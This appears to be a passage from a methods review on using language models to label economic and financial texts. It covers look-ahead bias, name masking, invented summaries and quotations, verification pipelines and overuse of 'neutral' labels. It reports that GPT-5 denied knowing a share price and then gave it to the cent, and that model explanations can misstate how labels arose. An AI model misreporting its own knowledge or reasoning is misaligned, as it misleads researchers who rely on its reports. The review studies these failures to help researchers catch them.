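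Researchers sometimes add a sentence to the prompt to make the model try harder. Wang and Song tested a request to work fast, a threat to remove annotators who disagreed with experts, and a bonus for every answer other than "cannot determine". The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on silent texts, in percentage points above the rate for synthetic names.

| Remembered label | Standard prompt | Speed | Threat | Bonus |
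|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The bonus rewards the wrong behaviour, so its effect is unsurprising. The threat is more worrying because its only demand is accuracy, which a conscientious researcher might also ask for. If accuracy means being right about the person, filling in a remembered fact is a good strategy, and about 98% of the labels produced under the extra pressure were true. Wang and Song recommend defining accuracy in the prompt as faithfulness to the text. Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points under all three additions.

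Two remedies brought GPT-5.6 Luna's rate to zero for occupation, age and country. One was a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure. The other was name masking, which replaced the name with "[PERSON]". Neither noticeably reduced accuracy on those three questions when the text contained the answer.

Wang and Song analysed gender separately because many first names suggest one. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a gender for about 32% of texts that did not indicate it, Claude for 14% and Gemini for 7%, across all names. On texts that did indicate the person's gender, the reminder made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious, and its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Masking raised its accuracy to 100%, because the pronouns were then the only clue. Masking would harm a project that needs to infer gender from names, such as a study of authors listed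 without pronouns.

The namesake reminder is of little use to economists, because an earnings call that names Apple is about Apple, and a sentence denying it would be false. Masking is easier to apply to company texts, but it removes more information from them than from a note about a choir.

### Look-ahead bias and the distraction effect

Finance researchers often run backtests, in which they score old news and check whether the scores would have predicted stock prices. A model trained on later text may already contain information about what happened next. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) gives the example of a headline announcing that Google will report its third-quarter 2019 results the next day. The headline is neither good nor bad news. A model whose training data covered the poor results might label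 it bad, which is look-ahead bias. A model with only a general impression that Google did well that year might label it good. Glasserman and Lin call this second error the distraction effect, because general knowledge of the company interferes with the reading of the text.

To compare the two, they had GPT-3.5 label headlines from 2015 to September 2021, within the period its training data covered, with and without the company's name and products. They then simulated a strategy that bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. On one collection of headlines, the strategy earned an average of 25.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a day with names and 31.0 without. On the other, which covered larger companies, it earned 10.7 with names and 13.8 without. Only the difference for the larger companies was significant at the usual 5% level.

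Glasserman and Lin had expected company names to help. They reasoned that look-ahead bias can only raise returns in a backtest, so the distraction effect must have been harmful and larger than that bias. But knowledge of the future can also lower returns if it concerns events after the trade has closed. GPT-3.5 labelled a headline about Pfizer's planned $160 billion purchase of Allergan as bad for Allergan's shares, but as good when a random string replaced Allergan's name. The shares rose 6% at first, and the deal collapsed six months later. If the first label reflected the collapse, it came from knowledge of the future, yet it counted as distraction because it lost money in a one-day trade.

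The difference between look-ahead bias and distraction matters to a forecaster. Look-ahead bias makes a strategy seem more profitable than it could have been, while distraction can make it seem worse and can also affect labels for new text. The difference matters less to someone who only wants to measure the tone of a headline, because both put outside knowledge into the label.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and later work found clearer signs of look-ahead bias. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Gao, Jiang and Yan asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, whether a company's shares rose or fell on a given date. The prompt contained the company's name, ticker symbol and date but no news. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the researchers added the probabilities of the first two:

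recall = P(up) + P(down)

The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" for Kodak on 29 July 2020. Kodak had announced a large government loan the day before, and its shares rose by about 318%. If a model labels the original headline "positive", the label may therefore come from its memory of the price jump instead of the content of the news.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the model's labels predicted outcomes better where this recall measure was high. With news headlines, a one-step increase in the label predicted a 0.21% higher return the next day. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the effect was 0.067 percentage points larger, an increase of about a third. They also used earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending two quarters later, which is close to what the economist wants to do. In that test, the effect grew by about 12%, and the result was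 barely significant.

For dates after the model's training data ended, recall fell almost to zero and the pattern was no longer statistically significant. The shorter test period could partly explain the loss of significance, but the fall in recall is hard to explain unless the model was relying on memory.

### Telling the model to ignore the future

One possible remedy is to tell the model to answer as if it were the day of the earnings call. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each fact, a model had to choose a value and label it as already known or predicted.

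With no date in the prompt, GPT-5 reported already knowing the outcome in 39% of cases. When the prompt told it to assume an earlier date, this fell to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, so the instruction mainly changed how the model described its answers. Asking the model what it remembers is also unreliable. When asked separately about recall, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" it to the cent. It picked the right value for 61% of the facts it claimed not to know, compared with about 27% expected by chance.

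This seems to conflict with the success of the namesake reminder. One difference is that Wang and Song allowed their models to answer "cannot determine", while Qian and colleagues required a value even when the model's response was that it didn't know it. An instruction to ignore memory may work better when the model has another acceptable answer, but neither experiment tested this directly.

The safest choice is to use only texts and outcomes from after the model's training data ended. This rules out look-ahead bias, though not distraction, and leaves the economist with only a year or two of calls. The developer's published cutoff can also differ from what the model retains. For Llama-3.3-70B, with a stated cutoff of December 2023, accuracy on these facts fell to chance after mid-2021, but its responses still claimed knowledge until early 2023. This gap is also a reason for caution with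 Gao and colleagues' recall measure, which records how readily a model commits to an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

### What masking removes from financial texts

Masking a company's name also removes information that helps a reader understand the text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs may be a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but of careful cost control at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements can read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

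To measure the loss, the researchers used 2,488 earnings calls from after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. The model could not have learned the outcomes, so any advantage of the full text was unlikely to come from look-ahead bias. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within twelve months, once from the full transcript and once from each of two masked versions. A standard program made one version by replacing names, dates and numbers with placeholders. A language model made the other by masking the transcript, then rewriting it if the model could still identify the company or date.

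| Transcript | Increase in downgrade probability per standard deviation of score | Company still identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 6.1 points | – |
| Placeholders | 4.7 points | 67% |
| Masked and rewritten by a model | 4.9 points | 9% |

Both masked versions predicted downgrades less well than the full text, and neither added detectable information once the regression included the full-text score. GPT-4o-mini could still name two thirds of the companies when placeholders were used. The more thorough method hid most of them without losing more of the signal, so researchers who decide to mask have little reason to use placeholders instead.

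The size of the loss depends on the task. When the researchers scored sentiment to explain share-price moves around the call, masking reduced the effect only from 2.49 to 2.33 percentage points per standard deviation.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether full transcripts predicted downgrades better in the year before the cutoff, as they should if the model remembered the downgrades. They did not, even when the researchers shortened the forecast to three months so that more of the outcomes would fall before the cutoff. This doesn't contradict the evidence from headlines, because the model, the outcome and the amount of news coverage differed. But it does mean that a drop in predictive power after masking doesn't prove that masking has removed look-ahead bias.

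The researchers then restored one kind of detail at a time. Restoring numbers and dates brought the effect back to 5.8 points, as did restoring the names of people and organizations, but restoring places brought it to only 4.9. They also asked the model to quote evidence for ten factors that S&P considers in its ratings. By their calculation, about 60% of the loss came from the model judging the same passage differently after masking, and about 40% came from it using different passages or finding none. The masked transcripts tended to get more pessimistic scores.

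Whether all of this is a loss depends on the purpose. If a company's name makes the layoffs sound better, a forecaster wants that information, but a researcher who measures only what managers said may not. Numbers are different because they are part of what the managers said. The economist could mask names and dates but keep amounts and percentages. However, Wu and colleagues grouped dates with other numbers, so their results do not show how well this would work.

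They also propose a measure of how much masking changes each document's score. R is the score from the full text and A is the score from the masked text, both standardized, and ρ is their correlation across all documents.

gap = |A/ρ − R|

In the downgrade data, ρ was about 0.90. A transcript with a full-text score of 1.0 and a masked score of 0.45 would have a gap of |0.45/0.90 − 1.0|, or 0.5. Where the gap was one standard deviation larger than average, the masked score predicted downgrades about 37% less strongly. The economist can calculate the gap without data on later outcomes, so she could use it to find the transcripts that masking altered most. The gap cannot show whether the altered part was useful context or unwanted memory.

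### Models trained only on earlier text

Masking would be unnecessary if the model had never seen later text. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, each on web pages collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. The models labelled 61,290 company news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price.

With these models, the researchers could also measure look-ahead bias fairly directly, by labelling the same headlines with and without knowledge of the future. When each headline was labelled by a model from the year before, a one-standard-deviation increase in the label predicted a 28.3 basis point higher return the next day. When the 2024 model labelled all the headlines, this rose to 33.0 basis points. The difference between the two sets of labels also predicted returns, by 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. The researchers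 think it unlikely that the 2024 model was simply better at reading headlines, since every model had the same design and about the same amount of training text.

These models, however, are weak by current standards. Yan and colleagues' models have 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters each and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. On seven tests of common-sense reasoning, the 2024 model averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. More important for labelling, the version trained to follow instructions averaged only 31.3% on a test of simple requirements such as length limits and required words. A model that often fails to meet such requirements is unlikely to apply a long codebook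 correctly.

Kelly and colleagues got better results by avoiding labels. They converted news articles into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the articles' content, and used those to choose shares. Portfolios based on the date-limited models performed similarly to those based on the final version of the same model, which had seen later text. This is encouraging for forecasting, but an economist cannot read an embedding to find out whether a manager spoke gloomily about debt.

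Qian and colleagues tried several date-limited models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which often chose the first option regardless of the question. A model can also still answer when it has no memory of the subject. Yan and colleagues' 2024 model invented an answer when asked about Claude Code, a product released in February 2025.

For now, these models are best used to check results from a stronger model, at least for a task as simple as labelling a headline good or bad. Historians have a similar option for much older text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on writing up to 1913 and mentions another family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

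### Why outside records miss the error

If Wang and Song had checked GPT-5.6 Luna's 359 labels against an encyclopedia, the model would have scored 98.6%. The same labels would have scored zero against the texts, so the few that the encyclopedia check marked wrong would have been a small part of the problem. Checking against an outside record cannot detect labels filled in from memory, because the record contains the same facts that the model remembered.

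The economist would have this problem when checking debt labels against balance sheets. The model could give companies with heavy debts more "negative" labels from memory, without using the transcripts, so finding that pattern would not show that the labels are good. Testing whether the labels predict later investment would not catch the error either, because a model that remembers the investment cuts will produce labels that predict them well.

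Human coders can also label from memory if they recognize the company and remember its history. Removing the name and date from the passages makes this less likely, but coders, like models, may then miss useful context. A random sample may also contain few passages in which a well-known company says nothing about a topic it is famous for.

A better test is to collect passages that never mention debt, from companies whose debt problems were widely reported, and have the model label them with the real company names left in. Any sentiment about debt that the model reports is then an error, even if it matches the company's actual finances. If the model reports none in 300 such passages, its true error rate on such passages is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce at least one error in about 95% of samples that size.

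If errors appear, the economist can run the same passages again with the names masked. These passages contain no information about debt, so masking can't remove useful context about it, as it could in passages that discuss debt. Errors that reliably disappear when the names are masked therefore almost certainly came from the model's memory. Any that remain have another cause, such as talk of squeezed margins.

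## Summaries, quotations and explanations of content that is not there

Researchers also ask language models for free text, such as a summary, a supporting quotation or a reason for a label. These answers are not limited to a fixed set of labels, so if managers did not mention debt, the model can always write that they did not. However, it often produces content that is not in the source text.

Suppose the economist sends the passage about orders and pay rises with the request "Summarise what the managers say about the company's debt." The words "what the managers say" presuppose that they said something. A correct answer has to reject part of the question, while the most likely continuation of a request for a summary is a summary. The model might return this invented example:

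> Management struck a cautious tone on debt, as higher labour costs reduced margins.

The second half is true, which makes the first half more convincing. If the economist then has a model score the summary instead of the passage, "negative" fits the summary, so the mistake is hard to see. A request such as "List three risks from the company's debt" is worse because it also assumes how many risks there are.

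### Ten kinds of invention in financial summaries

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), researchers at the bank BNY, define a hallucination in *From Tokens to Semantics* as any claim in a summary that the source text contradicts or does not support. They distinguish ten kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | What the managers said | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Our largest customer has borrowed heavily | The company has borrowed heavily |
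| Wrong number | Our debt fell by 3.2% | Debt fell by 3.7% |
| Flipped negation | We do not plan to borrow | The company plans to borrow |
| Confused timing | We repaid the loan in March and open a plant in June | The company will repay the loan in June |
| Invented cause | Margins fell. Separately, we refinanced | Refinancing reduced margins |
| Unsupported inference | Higher pay reduced our margins | Lower margins raise concerns about debt |
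| Added detail | We took out a loan | The company took out a $200 million loan |
| Merged claims | We borrowed to expand in Ohio. We also opened a plant in Texas | The company borrowed to expand in Ohio and Texas |
| Dropped qualifier | We may borrow if rates fall | The company will borrow |
| Over-generalisation | Our European unit cut its debt | The company cut its debt |

Most of these errors distort something the managers did say about debt. An unsupported inference can occur without any such statement, so it is the most likely error when the passage never mentions debt. A flipped negation can reverse a sentiment score, while a slightly wrong number usually leaves it unchanged. Dropped qualifiers matter most to researchers who study how cautiously managers speak.

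To test detection methods, Pawar and colleagues had a language model write financial texts of about 500 words with traps for each kind of error, such as several banks with similar names. They do not report how often each kind occurred, and rates from texts full of traps would be a poor estimate of the rates in ordinary texts.

In *Utilising Generative AI Tools to Monitor Systemic Risks in Global Banking* (2025), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) used Llama 3 70B to list up to seven negative factors from each section of banks' earnings calls. For a 2022 call by the Bank of Queensland, one item was "Rising interest rates pose a risk." The managers had named rising rates as a source of uncertainty, but the item left out that they also expected "further tailwinds" from them. The model returned the maximum of seven items, four of them from a single sentence. The HKMA counts these items to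 track how much banks discuss their risks, so the way a model splits a sentence can change the result.

### Tests with unanswerable questions

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models social-media posts with like and reply counts but none of the replies' text, then asked about the public reaction, so any description of what people thought was invented. When the models could answer in ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials, Claude Opus 4.8 in none, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98%. The nine open models ranged from 65% to 100%.

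A second test used customer-support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models, including Sonnet, invented nothing in prose. A model that passes a test on one kind of text can therefore fail on another. Usman suggests that training may discourage models from inventing what one person said more than from describing a crowd. A question about "the mood of the call" may be more like asking about a crowd than asking what a customer said.

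To test models on longer documents, Pawar and colleagues wrote 30 sets of five questions about a company's annual report, American guidance on banks' use of models, and the EU's AI Act. The fifth question in each set, such as one asking for the name of the company's Chief AI Officer, was supposed to have no answer in the document. The prompt told the models to write "Not provided in context" in such cases, but every set of answers from Llama 3.3 70B that received a valid label counted as hallucinated.

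That result is less serious than it sounds, because an error in any of the five answers could count, and at least one "unanswerable" question has an answer. That question asks what special provisions the AI Act makes for financial services, and the Act lets financial institutions meet some of its requirements through existing financial rules. A model that gave this answer would have disagreed with the gold answer.

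In a similar test, Schmidt, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora*, gave GPT-4o, now an old model, excerpts from newspaper articles about inflation and asked it to extract every claim that one event caused another. Experts found no such claim in four of the excerpts, but GPT-4o reported at least one in each.

GPT-4o averaged 2.32 claims per excerpt, close to the individual experts' averages of 2.22 to 2.36. But its counts varied about half as much, with a standard deviation of 1.15 compared with about 2. It tended to add claims where there were few and miss them where there were many, and these errors offset each other in the average. Its accuracy was 44%, compared with 67% to 74% for the experts, who had an advantage because the gold labels came from their own discussions.

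Schmidt and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o relied too heavily on the seven worked examples in the prompt. *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data* similarly reports that invented content in interview summaries was rare but often copied the sentence structure of the prompt's examples. Prompts with worked examples should therefore include at least one whose correct answer is that the text contains nothing relevant.

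### Invented quotations

Researchers who look for themes in interviews support each theme with quotations. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) had Microsoft's Copilot find themes and supporting quotations in five datasets that people had already analysed, then classed each quotation it gave as verbatim, modified or fabricated. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) gives their counts for one dataset of interviews with parents and practitioners.

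| Quotations | Published analysis | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 57 | 0 |
| Modified | 3 | 1 |
| Fabricated | 0 | 7 |

In *Correction* (2025), Jowsey and colleagues replaced their supplementary tables on quotations, so the exact counts call for some caution.

De Paoli objects mainly to the procedure. Jowsey and colleagues gave Copilot the whole dataset, asked for every stage of the analysis in one prompt and did little to refine that prompt. He argues that models do much better when researchers give them less text at a time, separate the steps and keep revising the prompt in response to the output. The Copilot result shows how badly a single large request could go in 2024, but it is not an estimate of the error rate for careful work today.

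### Confidence

If models were less confident about invented answers, researchers could use confidence to help detect them. Pawar and colleagues tested several ways to calculate confidence from a model's output. One of them, semantic entropy, involves asking the model the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning.

SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If six of ten summaries describe worries about debt and the other four report that the managers never mentioned debt, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten describe the same invented worry, the entropy is zero, as it would be for ten correct summaries.

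For 99% of the financial texts where the model hallucinated, all ten summaries fell into one group. They may not all have contained the same error, because the method compared whole summaries, and two that differ in a single number are still very similar.

The researchers then measured how often each method gave a hallucinated answer a higher uncertainty score than a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. On these summaries, the result for semantic entropy was 0.50 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.49 with GPT-5.4. The best of the thirteen methods for GPT-5.4 reached 0.75, but the same method reached only 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini. An economist who wanted to use an uncertainty score would therefore have to test it on their own model and texts.

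A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "95%". Pawar and colleagues did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt that the number is reliable. The model generates it in the same way as the rest of its answer, so a passage about squeezed margins that makes the model likely to write "negative" may also make it likely to write "95%". Models' other reports about themselves have also been unreliable. GPT-5, for example, wrote that it did not know a share price and then gave the price to the cent. The economist can check the stated confidence on a gold sample that includes passages with no mention of debt. If unsupported labels get about the same numbers as supported ones, the numbers can't be used to filter out unsupported labels.

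### Explanations

A model's explanation can sound right without showing how the model reached the label. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators gave especially high marks to a model's explanations of why it had selected interview segments. Such ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, but they can't establish that the stated reasons led to the selections.

For example, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer and gave an explanation based on the text. But when Wang and Song compared her name with other names in identical texts, the results suggested that the label came from her name.

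A correct label can also come with a bad explanation. *RealFin* (2026) includes finance questions for which the right choice is "None of the above". Several models, including GPT-OSS-120B, chose it more than 85% of the time on the English questions, but their reasoning was right in only 8% to 30% of cases. A researcher who checked only the answers would have thought these models were good at recognising when no answer was justified.

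A model generates text in order, so an explanation written after the label cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the label can influence it, but the model may still leave out the factors that mattered most to its choice.

A better test is to change the passage. If the model labels debt "negative", the economist can delete the sentence about pay and margins and run the passage again. If the label changes to "not mentioned", that sentence probably caused the "negative" label, whatever explanation the model gave. If the label stays the same, the model may have relied on something else, such as the company's name. The test requires extra runs, so it is more practical for a sample of labels than for all of them.

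### Permitting "nothing stated"

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what to write when the text lacks the requested information. In an earlier version of his test, Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no information about the reaction. This cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. The same instruction had no effect on four of six models when they filled in mandatory fields.

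The HKMA researchers first asked the model whether the managers discussed any negative factor, and told it to write "Nil" if they did not. As a check, they searched the summaries of 2019 calls for words such as "Covid" and "pandemic" and found none. This is good evidence that the model did not insert the pandemic into those summaries, but a word search would not detect an invented worry about funding costs.

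A model allowed to write "nothing stated" may do so even when managers discuss debt indirectly, so the economist should include some indirect mentions in the test sample.

### Checking that a quotation exists

The economist can also require the model to copy a passage word for word, then have a program search the transcript for it. This check takes almost no effort and catches fabricated quotations, but the prompt has to request exact wording explicitly. For *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, researchers first asked two models for "key quotes or phrases" from cancer patients. The models could paraphrase, which made the quotations hard to verify, so the researchers changed the prompt to require verbatim quotations.

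Asking for a quotation can imply that one exists, so the prompt should allow "no quotation" as an answer. For each of Usman's 20 untranscribed calls, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available, even in a required field.

A failed match doesn't prove that the model invented the quotation. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals for an exact match, and 90.12% passed. Some of the others failed only because the database stored quotation marks differently. To avoid such failures, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims, also accepts a match after standardising capital letters, spaces, dashes and quotation marks.

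Approximate matching allows small differences in wording, which makes it riskier than exact matching. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) accepted quotations that were sufficiently similar to the source. It counted 6.1% as hallucinated when it required 70% similarity, and 7.7% when it required 80%. Both thresholds would miss a serious error. For example, dropping "not" from a manager's statement "We do not expect to breach our debt covenants this year." removes only four of its 56 characters, including a space, so the altered version would pass. For clean transcripts, it is safer to standardise the formatting, require an exact match and read the quotations that fail.

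### Why a real quotation may not support the label

An exact match proves only that the quoted words are in the transcript. The model could label debt "negative" and quote "which reduced our margins", a real quotation about pay. It could also shorten the sentence about covenants to "expect to breach our debt covenants this year", which matches the transcript word for word but reverses the sentence's meaning.

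A quotation can also be real but come from the wrong speaker. If an analyst on the call asks, "Are you worried about your debt?", the question is not evidence of how the managers speak. The HKMA removed speakers' names and job titles before it sent the text to the model, which would make it harder to tell analysts' words from managers'. This matters less for the HKMA, which also wants analysts' concerns, than for an economist who studies managers.

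*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* shows how much the error rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. Under the narrowest definition, an average of 1.2% of the models' coded segments were hallucinations. The rate rose to 8.6% under a broader definition that included cases where the models had coded the interviewer's words, and to 12.4% when the researchers also counted segments that only partly matched the code.

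Some systems prevent invented quotations by having the model select passages instead of writing them, but the model can still select the wrong text. In *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which answers questions from research papers, only 30% to 40% of the words that general-purpose language models selected were in passages that people had marked as relevant. People can disagree about where a relevant passage ends, so some of the extra words may be harmless, but the figure is too low to assume that a real quotation is relevant.

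*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) therefore reports the share of exact matches separately from the accuracy of the extracted concepts. The economist should do the same, and have a human coder read a sample of quotations in context to judge whether they support the labels.

### Deleting unsupported claims

When there are too many quotations for people to read, a second model can judge whether each one supports its claim. Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, used this approach when extracting details such as search terms and eligibility criteria from the full texts of research reviews. Their verify-then-repair procedure has four steps.

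1. A language model fills in each field and copies a supporting passage from the review.
2. A program checks that the passage exists, allowing for small errors in the conversion from PDF, and a second model checks that it supports the value.
3. If either check fails, the program deletes the value and leaves a null.
4. The first model tries again on the empty fields, and its new answers go through the same checks.

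The researchers then compared 60 reviews with the extracted data by hand. The procedure worked well when a review stated its methods under clear headings. But in many of the partly filled records, the checks had deleted correct information that the model had found, most often when the evidence was spread over several sentences or needed some interpretation. The researchers accepted the loss because they preferred a smaller set of reliable entries.

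The same could happen with an earnings call. A manager mentions a $400 million loan due in March, and twenty minutes later another manager admits that the company has not found a lender. Together the statements are clearly negative about debt, but a checker that sees only the first would probably reject a negative label. Allowing several quotations for each label would help if the checker reads them together.

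Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are unsupported, and that the second model deletes 80 of those but also 90 of the 900 supported ones. The share of unsupported labels falls from 10% to 2.4%. But if the 90 lost labels come mainly from calls in which managers mention debt repeatedly, the index will understate the topic in the calls where they discuss it most.

The repair step also gives the model a second chance to produce an unsupported label. In this example, an unsupported label has a 20% chance of passing the check. If the model produces one on both attempts and the checks are independent, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

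Finally, a null can mean that the managers never mentioned debt or that the check deleted the label. An economist who always assumes the first would count some of the most complicated discussions of debt as no discussion. The program should therefore record "nothing stated" and "deleted by the check" as separate values, and keep the deleted answers so that someone can read a sample.

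## Overuse of "neutral", "none" and "other"

A language model can also miss content that is in the text. Suppose the managers say, "Interest on our loans took a third of this quarter's profit," and the model labels debt "neutral". The correct label is "negative", because the managers describe debt as hurting profits. The model has used a fallback label, a low-commitment category such as "neutral", "none", "no" or "other". Label collapse occurs when a model assigns one or two fallback labels to nearly all the texts, regardless of their content.

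Label collapse pulls the economist's debt index toward zero and makes pessimistic and optimistic companies look alike. It is easy to overlook because fallback labels are often right, and a column full of "neutral" could also come from a year of uneventful earnings calls.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

Part of the problem is that "neutral" can stand for four different situations.

| Situation | What the managers say |
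|---|---|
| Topic absent | We opened a warehouse in Ohio |
| Topic present, no evaluation | We ended the year with $400 million of debt |
| Positive and negative in balance | The new loan costs more but runs for longer |
| Coder unsure | Our lenders have been interesting to work with |

The economist's codebook reserves "neutral" for the second row. If a codebook allows it for all four rows, nobody can later tell from the spreadsheet which of the four a "neutral" label refers to.

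In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets*, Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-pro to label 1,490 sentences from two companies' annual reports and earnings calls. Each label gives the sentence's stance on a target (debt, earnings per share or sales). The prompt defined "neutral" to include sentences that did not mention the target and sentences whose stance was balanced or unclear. A separate rule required "neutral" whenever the sentence neither mentioned nor implied the target.

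One of the resulting "neutral" sentences gives only a company's year-end net debt. Another reports that sales grew in two product lines and fell in two others. A third reports that research spending fell as a percentage of sales, and o3-pro applied the rule for absent targets because "sales" was only the denominator. The researchers had already filtered out most irrelevant sentences, so few of their 183 neutral labels are likely to mean "absent". If someone used the same prompt on whole transcripts, most of the neutral labels would mean "absent".

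Counting passages that don't discuss a topic as neutral can reverse a comparison. Suppose company A discusses debt in 5 of 100 passages, four of them negative and one neutral. Company B discusses it in 20 of 100, six negative and 14 neutral. Over the passages that discuss debt, A averages −0.80 and B averages −0.30. If the other passages also count as neutral, A averages −0.04 and B −0.06, so B looks more negative. The second pair of averages may suit a study of how much negative talk about debt investors hear, but it doesn't measure the tone managers take when they discuss debt.

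Some researchers who study central banks keep the first situation apart. De Macedo Santos (2026), in *Reading Copom's Tone*, used a model to label sentences from 80 interest-rate statements by Brazil's central bank. A sentence could be hawkish (leaning toward higher rates), dovish (leaning toward lower ones), neutral or out of context. With H, D and N as the numbers of hawkish, dovish and neutral sentences, and w as the average strength of the hawkish or dovish phrases, each statement's score is

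score = (w_H × H − w_D × D) / (H + D + N)

Neutral sentences pull the score toward zero, while out-of-context sentences have no effect on it. The August 2026 statement had eight hawkish, two dovish and nine neutral sentences, and scored 0.232. If the model had labelled four of the nine neutral sentences "out of context", the score would have been 0.29. Even with this separate label, "neutral" covers both plain information and balanced sentences. *Words That Unite The World* (2025), a dataset of 25,000 annotated sentences from central banks, also separates "neutral" from "irrelevant".

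### Label collapse in Bengali comments

The most detailed study of label collapse, *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 58,000 mostly Bengali comments from six social media platforms. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labelled a quarter of the comments, and all four labelled a shared fifth. The labels covered topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. Human coders then labelled 500 comments for comparison.

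| Label | Humans | Model average | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic "other" | 291 | 357 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Neutral | 316 | 387 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Negative | 90 | 75.5 | 23 | 29 | 19 | 231 |
| Positive | 94 | 37 | 31 | 11 | 11 | 96 |
| Hateful | 46 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 13.5 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |

On average, the models used "neutral" 387 times, compared with 316 for the humans, and "hateful" 14 times, compared with 46. But the average describes none of the models well. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok labeled about nine in ten comments "neutral". Claude used "neutral" far less often than the humans did, and "negative" more than twice as often as they did.

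Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions, with some reason. Their rules required "other" for an unclear topic, "neutral" for an unclear sentiment and "no" for doubtful cases of hate or sarcasm. The models' prompt also included the line "Prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate." But the human coders followed the same default rules, so those rules cannot explain the whole gap. Claude's counts also show that the instructions do not always produce collapse. The study did not include a second run without the default rules, which would have measured their effect.

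The models also received the comments as a spreadsheet file, with the rules in a separate document. A chatbot given a whole file may write a short program that searches for keywords and gives every unmatched comment the default label. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether that happened, and sending one comment at a time avoids this uncertainty.

The headline results also need correcting. Pramanik and colleagues report that the models missed 79% of hateful comments and 75% of sarcastic ones, but the counts in the table give shortfalls of 70% [(46 − 14)/46] and 61% [(35 − 13.5)/35]. The higher figures match different ratios in the paper's text, where the models found a fifth as many hateful comments as the humans and a quarter as many sarcastic ones. The higher figures may come from an older set of counts.

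These shortfalls are differences in totals, so they give only the lowest possible miss rate. A model could flag 46 comments as hateful, all of them wrongly, and have no shortfall. A model that flags 14 comments can have found at most 14 of the 46 hateful ones, so if the table is right, the models missed at least 70% of the hateful comments on average. Calculating the actual rate would require matching the labels comment by comment.

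### High agreement on a rare category

When a category is rare, two coders can agree almost all the time without ever finding the same case. If each says "yes" to 10 of 1,000 comments, and never to the same one, they still agree on the other 980. Researchers often take agreement between models as a sign of good labels, but it is weak evidence for rare categories.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
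|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 0 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 980 |

They agree on 980 comments, or 98%. Two coders who each said "yes" at random to 1% of comments would agree on 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%. Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = −0.01

If they had chosen five of the same comments, agreement would have been 99% and kappa 0.49. Agreement is only one percentage point higher when the two coders share half their cases than when they share none.

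Sarcasm in the Bengali comments is close to the first situation. All four models answered "no" for about 96% of the shared comments, and they never all called the same comment sarcastic. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two coders, was −0.001.

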